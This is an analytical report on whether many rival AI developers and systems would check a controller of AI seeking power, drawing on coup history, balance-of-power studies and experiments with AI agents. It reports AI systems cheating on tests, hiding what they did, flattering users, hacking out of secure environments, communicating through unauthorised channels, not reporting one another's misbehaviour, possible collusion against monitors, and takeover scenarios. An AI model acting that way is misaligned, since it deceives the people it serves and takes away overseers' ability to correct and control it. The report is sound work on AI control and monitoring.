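If the systems' failures are perfectly correlated, nine systems are no safer than one. One reason to expect some correlation is that developers train their models in similar ways. *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, blames recent misbehaviour on training that relentlessly optimises models for imperfect measures, such as user approval, completed tasks and test scores. Models trained this way may learn to cheat on tests, hide what they did or flatter users. Developers that compete on the same measures could produce the same faults without sharing any code. The newsletter *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Two companies are too few to estimate a correlation, but the incidents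 are consistent with a shared cause.

Copying makes the problem worse. A reader of Barak's essay argued that a population of AI systems is nothing like a population of humans, because the most powerful AI can copy itself until it runs on most of the available compute. A million copies of one model count as a single system in the table because they share any fault in the original. Another reader agreed but expected different companies' systems to have different values, partly because each company can create its own training data. The number of separately trained models is then a better guide to safety than the number of copies or customers, but even separate models may have learned from similar data.

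Barak's argument also depends on how correlated the systems' faults are. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If there are many systems and their faults are independent, about 10% of the world's AI will be misaligned, and the aligned majority can probably contain it. If the faults are fully shared, there is a 90% chance that all of the AI is aligned and a 10% chance that none of it is. The expected share of misaligned AI is 10% either way, but if all of it is misaligned, there is no aligned majority to contain it.

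### Would misaligned systems work together?

The nine-system example treats aligned systems as allies and misaligned ones as opponents, but it leaves out how the misaligned systems treat one another. They may have different aims and still agree that they would all do better if people lost control. Christiano notes that AI systems may have goals that are easier to state precisely than human values. They could then agree on an explicit compromise and act as one while people were still arguing about how to govern a joint project.

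AI systems have a reason not to help take people's property, since doing so would weaken the rules that protect their own. Similarly, if a country seized the wealth of everyone over 80, the rest of the population would worry that theirs could be next. This argument is weaker if AI systems can verify one another's promises, because they could then protect themselves without rules that also protect people.

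In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak gives a different reason to doubt that current systems would collude. He thinks their misalignment is bounded, meaning that when a model fails at a task, the failure is related to that task. The model may follow the letter of its instructions and ignore their purpose, or break obvious rules to finish, but it does not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated long-term goal.

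If that is right, one AI can monitor another. The first does its task while the second looks for misconduct, and they have no common goal to collude over. A single monitor may still miss violations, but if each monitor detects 60% of them independently, three together detect about 94%. Adding monitors doesn't help if they are colluding with the system they watch. Monitors also don't have to be weaker than the systems they watch, which they would have to be if people trusted only weak models.

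Barak's evidence is that models can already carry out long plans without showing this kind of scheming. An OpenAI model recently refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture, and the summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long. But he does not define bounded misalignment precisely or try to prove that it is the main kind, and he accepts that scheming could emerge in more capable systems. Some people think today's models already scheme and hide it well.

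Barak wrote this before the attack on Hugging Face became public. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models communicated through unauthorised channels during the incident. *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, interprets the attack as an attempt to succeed at a task by unintended means, which fits bounded misalignment. A former OpenAI safety worker, writing in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, points out that none of the 1,200 agents reported the misbehaviour. This only partly counts against Barak's view, because agents with similar tasks can share an interest in breaking a rule without any hidden plan. But it suggests that a monitor should have no stake in the success of the system it watches.

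To refute bounded misalignment, researchers would have to show that a monitor recognised misconduct and deliberately didn't report it, although its own task gave it no reason to stay silent. A missed violation would not be enough, since the monitor may have been unable to detect it or may have misunderstood its instructions. They could test this by giving the monitor the same evidence about a human and about another AI. If it reliably reported the human but covered for the AI, in many settings and without any instruction or reward for doing so, that would be strong evidence against Barak's claim, and stronger still if the two AIs came from different developers. The experiments closest to this test, covered in a later section, examine whether agents shield one another.

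If misalignment is bounded, however, there is less need for rivals to supply monitors, because a company could monitor its model with a second copy of it. Rivals would still be useful if the company did not want to check, or kept its findings to itself. If misalignment is not bounded, people would want monitors of unrelated design, which seem less likely to collude, but would have less reason to trust any of them.

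### Competition and safety work

The number of developers may also affect how likely each system is to be aligned. A developer who fears losing a race has less time for testing. The former OpenAI safety worker writes in DT Next that the big AI companies keep developing technology they concede might cause human extinction, arguing that somebody else will build it if they don't. In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI industry employees signed a public letter calling for an option to manage the pace of frontier development worldwide.

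The nine-system example shows how much such pressure could matter. Suppose a single developer without competitors would have a 70% chance of producing an aligned system. Nine independent developers who were equally careful would have a 90% chance of producing an aligned majority. If racing cut each developer's chance of success to 50%, the chance of an aligned majority would also fall to 50%, below the single developer's 70%. The nine do better than the single developer only if each one's chance stays above about 58%. If their faults are fully shared, any loss of care makes nine developers worse than one.

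Competition may also reward safety, because customers don't want agents that delete their files or break into other companies. Barak thinks safety will become essential to usefulness as people give AI more important work, but he doesn't expect markets to solve the problem in time. Commercial aviation had strong reasons to avoid crashes, but it still took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold. Markets also do little about faults that stay hidden until they cause a disaster. Barak therefore wants developers to always devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute to safety. A developer that adopts this rule alone gives its competitors an advantage, so the rule would probably have to apply to all developers.

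He is unsure that a pause would reduce the pressure. If companies had to stop training new models but could keep selling existing ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. Governments might also push research as close as possible to the limit they had agreed on.

### Losing control without a culprit

Competition could also take control away from people without any AI seizing it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a future in which companies automate their management because those that do so grow faster. The automated companies trade more and more with one another. By the time people realise the companies are harming them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. Critch argues that replacing any one company or AI would make little difference, because the same pressures would act on its replacement.

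In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to governments and culture. They argue that once AI ends the dependence on human labour that Ball describes, institutions have less reason to serve people. They also argue that when people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to resist losing it in another. For example, companies that rely on AI labour could use their profits to lobby for laws that favour it.

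Two hypothetical companies start at the same size. One has people review its important decisions and grows by 20% a year, while the other leaves those decisions to AI and grows by 40%. After ten years, the company with human review has only about 18% of their combined business. This can happen even if every AI does exactly what its controller wants and no investor or customer wishes people harm.

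Rivals are a poor check here because there is nobody to remove. The company head's three rivals could unite against her if someone captured her, but here all four holders would contribute to the problem, and any that slowed down alone would fall behind the others. Adding holders makes it harder for them to agree on a common limit. A single dominant holder could keep people in charge without falling behind, although it might choose not to.

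People may also find it hard to tell what is happening. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world full of AI systems that think quickly and have seen far more data about their fields than any human. Today, someone who deploys an AI usually has to understand the field quite well, but AI may take over the work of deploying it too. Voters and managers would then be judging a system they no longer understood by results that other AI systems reported.

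Barak is more optimistic about politics. He thinks that as long as the United States remains a democracy, widespread economic pain from AI would force the government to act, since fear or dislike of AI is one of the few issues that unite voters of both main parties. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that condition may not hold, because a government that gets its money and soldiers from AI has less need to listen to voters. Both could be right at different times, since voters might be able to impose limits while governments still depend on them but find it much harder later.

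AI might also make it easier for competitors to agree on limits. Some supporters of decentralised AI expect personal AI agents to find, negotiate and enforce deals that would now cost too much to arrange. Companies could then promise to keep people in charge of important decisions if their competitors did the same. Critch and others have studied programs that can read each other's code and cooperate because each can verify how the other will respond. But misaligned systems could use the same ability to make deals against people, so it protects people only if most of the systems using it are aligned.

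## Historical record: coups, divided forces and balances among states

Rulers had reason to doubt the loyalty of their own forces long before AI. An army strong enough to protect a ruler can also depose him, so many rulers have kept a second armed force to guard against the first. States have formed alliances against would-be conquerors, and some have invaded other countries to replace the rulers there. Scholars have counted and compared many of these cases.

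### Armies that guard against armies

Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) counted 55 attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Syria had three successful coups in 1949 alone. Attempts became much rarer in Syria after Hafez al-Asad took power in 1970, and in Iraq under Saddam Hussein, who became president in 1979. Both men were still in office when Quinlivan wrote, despite military defeats.

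Quinlivan credits coup-proofing, the steps a regime takes to prevent a military coup, with protecting the regimes in Syria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. These regimes gave the posts most important in a coup to relatives and members of trusted ethnic or religious groups. They built armed forces parallel to the regular army and several security agencies that spied on the army and on one another. This was expensive, and in Iraq and Syria it left the regular army too politicised to fight as well as it could have.

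Trusted people were also scarce. The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000 people, while keeping order by force in Ulster took about 20. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 joined Syria's security forces, they would number 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. The same method gives these results for the other groups he lists as close to the rulers:

| Trusted group | Share of the country's population | Men aged 20 to 39 per 1,000 people in the country |
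|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein's tribe, Iraq | 0.1% | 0.14 |
| Royal family, Saudi Arabia | 0.2% | 0.29 |
| Alawites, Syria | 12% | 13.7 |
| Sunni Arabs, Iraq | 20% | 28 |

Saddam Hussein's tribe was too small to supply Iraq with even as many police per person as the United States has, so he had to arm people outside it. AI systems that obey one person would remove this limit.

Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so we can't tell from his cases how often coup-proofing fails. Coup-proofing also didn't protect two of the regimes from threats other than coups. An American-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003, and rebels drove out al-Asad's son in 2024.

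### What rival forces achieve

To find out whether rival forces prevent coups, researchers have to study rulers who fell as well as those who survived. De Bruin did this in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) for counterbalancing, the part of coup-proofing in which a ruler sets up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's chain of command. For her later book on the subject, she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, press reports and other sources to record who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force in 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

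Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. One possible reason is that commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so they cannot easily plot together. Another is that members of a presidential guard have a reason to fight because they expect a new regime to disband or demote them. De Bruin closely examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found much more evidence for the second reason. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* adds that she found only weak links between an army's strength and either counterbalancing or coup success, so strength probably does not explain the lower success rate.

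If the company head won, the competing company and the national security service could each expect to lose their independence, so each would have a reason to resist her even without a prior agreement. Their leaders would still have that reason after automating the work of everyone below them.

The evidence on deterrence is less encouraging. De Bruin found no fewer coup attempts against rulers who counterbalanced, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force, perhaps because soldiers resent losing money and status to a rival. But rulers may also create new forces because they expect a coup, and De Bruin acknowledges that her data cannot rule this out.

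The kind of force may matter too. The risk of a coup attempt rose after rulers created militias and intelligence services, but not by a statistically significant amount after they created presidential guards or militarised police. Her case studies only partly fit this pattern. Cuba and Sierra Leone set up paramilitary police and avoided a successful coup, while Mali's ruler set up a militia and was overthrown. Ghana's president was also overthrown, although he had created a presidential guard.

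Other researchers disagree about deterrence. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covers the world from 1961 to 2000, found that counterbalancing and giving the army more resources both deter attempts. Gutmann, an economist whose own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing, would like to see whether De Bruin's results on coup success change with other ways of measuring it. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* found that sophisticated coup-proofing in the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013 ended runs of repeated coups and gave rulers more time, but that the general risk of a coup stayed high.

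About half of all coups succeed. Capozza (2026) uses a model in *When Coups Win* to argue that this rate reflects when plotters choose to act rather than how strong regimes are, which is another reason to be careful with success rates. In the model, if a regime becomes harder to overthrow, plotters wait for a better opportunity, so they make fewer attempts but succeed in about the same share of them. De Bruin found nearly the opposite pattern. If both are right about how plotters usually behave, then plotters facing rival forces either overestimated their chances or were angry enough to accept worse ones. Rivals could then stop a company head's attempt to take power even if their presence had not deterred her from trying.

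Rival forces can also make a failed coup bloodier. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood*, reports that just under half of coup attempts cause deaths. Few lead to civil war, but the risk is higher when the ruler has a separate armed force to counterbalance the military. In the Dominican Republic, the 1963 coup was bloodless, while the 1965 attempt escalated into a civil war. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, adds that rulers who fear a coup hesitate to send their best-trained guards away to fight rebels. A developer or government that kept its best AI at home to watch a domestic rival could face a similar choice about whether to redeploy it against a foreign threat.

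### Why officers wait for one another

The small forces that carry out many coups would lose a battle with the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Singh's *Seizing Power* explains how this can happen, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data he compiled on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh defines a coup attempt as an explicit action by some part of the armed or security forces to overthrow the government (quoted in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). He counts an attempt as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week and the new government is substantively different.

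Singh compares coups to coordination games, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. An officer who joins the losing side may face prison or death, so he tries to guess which side his colleagues will support. Singh rejects the ideas that coups work like battles, which the stronger side wins, or like elections, which the more popular side wins. In Ghana, many officers told him that they wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers by joining the likely winner, and that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

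Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain. They seize the main radio station and announce that the army has already joined them, and officers who believe this may then join. Coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, partly because generals have more control over what other officers hear. During the Soviet coup of 1991, Boris Yeltsin's supporters were weaker than the plotters but persuaded much of the country that officers and soldiers were deserting. The plotters were almost certain that their troops would disobey, and called off their attack on the parliament.

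Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts Singh's general theory but thinks he goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data leave out every coup before 1950. In the Japanese revolt of February 1936, some undecided officers had begun to lean towards the rebels when the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt. His orders were almost sacred, so support for the rebels collapsed. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station, but the president spoke to the nation through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. A plotter today would find it hard to silence every other source of news.

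These cases still depended on people who could change sides. If a plot needs ten units and each commander independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is only about 35%. If an obedient AI commands each unit, all ten obey. Such an AI does not change sides because of radio news about who is winning or a rumour like the one Yeltsin's supporters spread.

Only the controllers would then hesitate. The company head's three rivals would still have to guess what the others will do, as officers do now, but they are few enough to talk to one another directly. Their own forces would not desert either, so a coup might become more like a battle, and the balance of strength would matter more. In Capozza's model, undecided officers rush to pick a side rather than free-ride on others' efforts, because the winners of a coup purge the losers. A rival who expected the company head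 to win could rush to join her for the same reason.

People on both sides of a coup also tend to hold back from destroying each other, because they want to rule the country without ruining it. They often surrender or flee once they seem to be losing. AI soldiers need not share this reluctance, since whether they fight to the end would depend on their controllers' orders.

### When the ruler is the plotter

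Counterbalancing protects whoever is in power. Rival forces can defend the government if the head of the AI company attacks it. But if the captured controller is the head of state, the same forces may answer to her, and they protect her from officers who want to remove her. De Bruin says her book covers traditional military coups, not self-coups, in which leaders use their office to seize more power. It also concentrates on countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States.

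Self-coups have often depended on whether the army supported them. The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* lists failures in Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, and Peru and Brazil in 2022, each after the military refused to support the president. The decisive check in these countries was that the president's own subordinates refused, which soldiers intent-aligned with the president would not have done.

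Stable democracies generally rely less on rival armed forces than on other safeguards. Citizens and officials agree on who has the right to govern, so they know whom to support in a crisis. Legislatures, courts and state governments can each block some decisions. Soldiers learn that they should stay out of politics. In an interview for Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin said the US military has internalised this norm as part of its professional ethics.

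If the United States has avoided military coups without keeping a presidential army to fight the regular one, then dividing force among several armed groups may not be the main lesson of the record on coups, and adding more groups may not make a country safer. It could also weaken the norm against coups, because each new force would have to consider when to fight the others. However, legitimacy and professional norms work through people who decide whether to obey, so these safeguards too would weaken if obedient AI took over those people's jobs.

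### Alliances against a dominant state

States share no constitution that establishes whom officers must obey, so strength and self-interest matter more between states than within one. The think tank Defense Priorities (2024) notes that "balance of power" has several meanings. Here it means the prediction that states will combine to stop any one of them from dominating the rest.

William Wohlforth and colleagues tested this prediction in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), using eight case studies from different parts of the world that span more than 2,000 years. They found no general tendency towards balance. In a companion book, several of them concluded that balanced and unbalanced distributions of power have been about equally common. The success of European coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon is therefore a poor guide to how rivals usually behave.

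China's Warring States period shows how balancing can fail. Seven major states competed for more than two centuries, and the others formed several alliances against Qin, the strongest. Qin broke the alliances with bribes and separate deals. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered its six rivals one after another, much as the company head does in the last row of the earlier table on combat. To explain such failures, Wohlforth and colleagues point to free-riding, uncertainty about which state was the real threat, and rivals' failure to copy the reforms that had made the leader strong. They also stress that a conqueror who can govern conquered territory grows stronger with each victory, while one who cannot may exhaust himself.

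However, balancing can work without every state joining. The alliance that defeated the Persian invasion of 480 BC included only a few dozen of several hundred Greek cities, and some of the others fought for Persia.

In a study of Europe from 1495 to 1999, Jack Levy and William Thompson found that states had a strong tendency to form alliances against the leading land power once it held about a third or more of the great powers' military capabilities. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), they found much less balancing against the leading sea power. As naval power became more concentrated, opposing alliances became rarer and smaller, and states were more likely to join the leader than to oppose it. They argue that a large army threatens its neighbours' territory, whereas sea powers such as Britain mainly wanted access to markets.

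The company head's 40% share is above the level at which European states tended to unite against a land power. But an AI company that sells services to its rivals may look more like a sea power, because its customers benefit from its strength and may rely on it for their own defence. If the company head is captured and starts preparing an attack, they may recognise the danger only after years of helping the company grow.

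Even successful balancing can be slow. France fought seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815 and defeated the first five. The later coalitions could try again because Britain, Russia and Austria had kept their own armies and governments after earlier defeats. Rivals who face a rapidly improving AI may not get another chance after a defeat.

### The American nuclear monopoly

A large lead does not always end in conquest. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not disarm the Soviet Union, and its monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Anyone who expects the leader in AI to dominate the world has to explain why the United States did not do so in those years.

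One explanation is that the lead was smaller than it looked. According to declassified government figures, the United States had only 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. Few aircraft could carry them. Military planners doubted that the bombs would defeat the Soviet Union quickly, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response.

Another explanation is that American leaders did not want to attack. They had just demobilised most of a wartime army, voters were tired of war, and many Americans associated surprise attacks with Pearl Harbor. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg has documented that some American officials seriously discussed preventive war in the years after the Soviet test, when the United States had many more bombs. The government still rejected the idea.

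American leaders also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Soviet spies had helped shorten the gap by passing on details of the American design.

These explanations have different implications for AI. If scarcity held the United States back, a leader who could copy her best systems onto millions of chips would be less constrained, though she would still need weapons and factories. If the reluctance of leaders and voters mattered most, the case is reassuring while the company head is decent, but not after someone has captured her. If misjudged timing mattered, a leader with better forecasts might act before she lost her lead. We can't tell from a single case how much each factor contributed, and all of them may have been necessary.

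### Removing a foreign ruler

Alexander Downes's *Catastrophic Success* (2021) examines what happened after outsiders removed a ruler, using about 120 cases from the past two centuries. It includes only rulers who fell, so it cannot show how often attempts succeed. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) includes failed attempts, but only covert ones by the United States during the Cold War. There were more than 60 such attempts to replace foreign governments, and about two in five succeeded. Because these operations were secret and many were small, a full invasion by a strong coalition might have better odds.

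Downes found that removal made civil war more likely, made the new leader more likely to lose office violently, and did not reduce the chance of later conflict between the two countries. One main reason he gives is that an invasion can break up the old army and leave armed men without pay or commanders, as happened in Iraq after the occupation authorities dissolved the army in 2003. The other is that the new leader has to satisfy both the foreign power that installed him and his own people, who often want opposite things.

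Outsiders may be more likely to intervene in already unstable countries, so some of the later violence might have happened anyway. The results also vary. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies after 1945, but Downes and Jonathan Monten found in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) that foreign intervention rarely produces democracy in countries without favourable conditions, such as relative wealth.

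After defeating the company head, her rivals would therefore still need to find someone whom both her former subjects and the coalition could accept, and they might disagree about who that was.

### What carries over to AI

The speed of AI makes the evidence from coups more relevant than the evidence from wars between states. A coalition against Napoleon could spend months raising an army, but the Japanese revolt of 1936 lasted four days and the Soviet coup three. In that time, rivals could use only existing forces close enough to intervene. A presidential guard is useful partly because it is already at the palace. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that they were more likely to succeed if the plotters captured the leader, and that capture was less likely when the regime had such a guard. The AI equivalent would be a rival that already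 had the ability and authority to cut off the company head's chips or electricity before anyone captured her. A treaty that only committed governments to hold talks might be too slow.

Secrecy makes the coup evidence less useful. Singh's data exclude conspiracies that never led to open action, so they don't measure how often rivals detect a hidden plot. Until now, plotters have usually had to reveal themselves by recruiting officers, moving troops or seizing a radio station. If the company head can place AI systems secretly loyal to her in the army, she may not have to reveal anything until they have disarmed her opponents. De Bruin found that rivals often resist once a coup begins, but in this case they might no longer be able to.

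Copying AI systems could help either side. Soviet spies passed on the design of the atomic bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to make plutonium and build the weapon. A rival who stole a trained AI could run it as soon as he had enough chips, so a monopoly on the software might end much faster than the American monopoly on the bomb did. Copying would also make conquests easier to hold. Qin needed officials to govern each state it took, whereas the company head could install copies of her systems in a captured data centre within days.

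The largest difference is the loss of human subordinates who can refuse orders. Rivals could no longer expect a captured controller's forces to hesitate or split, as the Soviet plotters feared theirs would in 1991. Removing the controller might do less damage afterwards in one respect, because switched-off AI soldiers do not take their weapons home and start an insurgency. But who inherits the company head's assets would matter more, because her successor would not need to win soldiers' loyalty.

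## Experiments: crisis games, cyber contests and AI agents that shield one another

History has no case in which every side had soldiers who could not desert. Researchers can get closer to such a case with games in which people play the leaders of AI companies and governments, or AI agents face each other directly. They can also repeat a game with one condition changed, which is impossible with a real coup. The main weakness is that the players know or may guess that the crisis is invented, and they lose nothing if it ends in disaster.

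### People who play an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise about the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. They are racing towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A typical game has 8 to 12 players, and each turn represents two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two political or military actions and decides how to spend its research effort, without seeing the others' choices. It can keep either choice secret.

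Players formed coalitions mostly along national lines. The Chinese government and the Chinese company often planned every turn together, although nobody had told them to. American companies usually sided with their government, but they deceived it much more often than Chinese companies deceived theirs. Because nationality decided the sides, these were not balancing coalitions. Once four teams have formed two blocs, no uncommitted team is left to shift the balance between them.

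In "quite a few games", the trailing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from finishing its AI. In a typical case, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close to success and launch a joint cyber operation to halt the work or steal it. This is some evidence that rivals will act against a leader at considerable risk to themselves. But the attackers were reacting to the lead, as in Fearon's account of preventive war, and might have attacked an honest leader just as readily. A successful theft also gave them the same AI, so they then posed the danger.

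Few games ended early because one side had gained a decisive strategic advantage. More often, several teams completed their AI on the final turn, and the facilitator rolled dice to decide whether each system was safe. If any was unsafe, the story ended badly. Because this outcome was built into the rules, the games can't show whether a single misaligned system is enough for disaster.

The last turns were often violent. One bloc frequently led in research while the other had stronger cyber forces, which it used to steal the leader's work at the last moment. Sometimes the leader's side pooled its cyber defences, but the theft still succeeded. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Open military conflict never improved the outcome, because it destroyed data centres, deprived the teams of researchers and safety work, and gave everyone a reason to hurry.

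Cutting off the supply of chips slowed AI development in the games but did not stop it, and attempts to cut off chips made the world less stable. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason China acted against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The fighting then set American companies back, and China sometimes gained if it could restart the factories.

Agreements to slow down were rare. In the few games that had one, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with a large research programme was not. Facilitators also explicitly offered almost every team about to deploy its AI the option to delay for safety, and none took it. Many of these players worked on AI risk or were training to, which makes ignorance of the danger an unlikely explanation.

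Early, unstructured versions of the game also included other actors. Teams that neither did advanced AI research nor directly governed it could do little and rarely affected the outcome. This is discouraging for Barak's hope that courts, the press and citizens could help check an executive, although in his proposal those actors would have strong AI of their own.

These findings suggest what may happen, but not how often. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use words such as "common" and "quite a few" instead of counts, and the facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators had also designed the game, decided the results of unusual moves and helped write the paper. The rules gave each team conditions for victory, which may have encouraged racing. Players had no careers, cities or families at risk, so they may have been more willing to attack than real leaders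 would be.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, can play many more games than people can. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

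In every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced one side's action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew this was an accident.

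No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, however bad its position. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when each side found the other's threats credible. All-out nuclear attacks happened but were rare.

If the company head and her rivals let systems like these decide for them, an ultimatum demanding that she give up her data centres might start the war it was meant to prevent. The risk is smaller if she decides herself, because an obedient system will surrender if she orders it to. But leaders may delegate more decisions as events speed up, and even if they don't, an adviser that never recommends concessions could influence them.

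Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. Payne reports that one model seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. Rivals of a fast-improving controller would also face a deadline, the day she becomes too strong to remove. A model that seemed cautious in ordinary tests might not stay cautious as that day approached.

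There were only three games of each type between two models, so other models or scenarios could easily give a different result. The game also had only two players, so neither could look for an ally, stay neutral or change sides. It tests how models handle a confrontation, but not whether they form a coalition.

Earlier simulations did include several countries. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run nations in invented crises and scored how far they escalated. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) treats that work as its closest precedent and also mentions WarAgent, which simulated the two world wars. The language models of 2024 are now far out of date.

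### Promises and dominant players

The board game Diplomacy more closely resembles the company head's situation, because each player commands one of seven European powers and needs allies to succeed. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested language models in a version of the game that lets players negotiate. The models broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept promises to defend others or stay neutral more often.

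This pattern would favour the company head, who needs only one of her three rivals to stay neutral. If each rival had a 22% to 40% chance of keeping a promise to attack, independently of the others, the chance that all three would keep it would be only 1% to 6%. She could trust a rival's promise to stay out more than the rivals could trust each other's promises to attack.

However, Diplomacy is famous for rewarding betrayal, and the models' main opponents were small. Players also face no consequences for lying once the game ends. Whether an obedient system keeps a promise would depend on its controller's orders, so the results are better evidence of the advice it might give than of what it would do.

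*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) examines what happens when one agent has more power than the rest. Groups of agents share a resource that runs out if they take too much. In some groups, a dominant agent can act earlier than the others or has greater rights to take from it. Across eleven models, adding a dominant agent cut the groups' survival rate by 64.9% on average, and by as much as 87.3%.

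The other agents had no means of stopping the dominant one, because the simulation did not include communication, penalties or coalitions. It therefore shows how much damage an unchecked dominant actor can do, but not whether a check would fail. A version in which the weaker agents could warn one another and jointly punish the dominant one would be much more informative. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* recommends adding such institutions in future work.

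*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (April 2026) called research on how larger groups of language models form coalitions "conspicuously absent from the literature". It proposes a mathematical framework in which each agent belongs to exactly one coalition at a time. This suits agents that divide up work, since an agent with limited computing power can't join every team. Political coalitions are harder to model because their members can lie about which side they are on. For example, the security service could promise to help the company head's rivals while secretly working for her.

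### Agents that attack and defend the same machines

The theory of attack and defence left open which side gains more from AI in cyberspace. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested this in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) with agents that attacked and defended at the same time. They ran 23 15-minute matches on Hack The Box, a platform for security training. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent defending its own machine and another attacking its opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so neither side had a better model.

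The 46 team results look very different depending on what counts as a successful defence:

| What the team achieved | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

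Balassone and colleagues found that defence succeeded almost twice as often as attack under the loosest definition of success, a statistically significant difference. They found no significant difference under the two stricter definitions. The stricter definitions matter because repairing one flaw is little use if others remain, and a hospital can't protect its patient records by switching off the computer it needs to read them.

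The two sides may still have been unequal. With only 46 results, the gap between attack at 28.3% and the strictest kind of defence at 15.2% is very uncertain. A standard estimate of the gap ranges from about 4 percentage points in favour of defence to about 30 in favour of attack.

The percentages also measure different things. The attackers failed to enter 33 of the 46 machines, but only 7 teams met the strictest definition of defence. The other 26 machines stayed secure even though their defenders had repaired nothing or had disrupted a service. In those cases, the attacker may have been too weak or too slow. The strictest definition doesn't rule this out either, because it also counts a machine as defended if the attacker never found a way in.

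Break-ins decided few of the matches. Twelve were draws, and only 3 of the 11 wins came from capturing the hidden files that prove a break-in. The other eight went to the team that had kept its services running better. Only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine.

A real organisation has many machines, however, and an attacker may need to enter only one. If an attacker had a 28.3% chance of entering each machine, independently of the others, trying ten would get them into at least one about 96% of the time. Rivals trying to break into the company head's network would have the same advantage, though entering one computer falls far short of disabling a data centre.

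*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a related study, pitted a model called alias1 against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 20-minute matches on ten machines. Attackers again rarely succeeded. This suggests that the failures in the first study were not peculiar to one model, though both studies used short matches on practice machines.

Both studies are a poor guide to late 2026. They used models from 2025, which predate Mythos. Defenders started with full administrative access to their own machines, while attackers knew only their target's network address. That difference in access is realistic, but the attackers had 15 minutes, and a patient attacker would have weeks. Balassone and colleagues also developed the software that ran the agents, and they conclude that defenders should adopt tools of this type.

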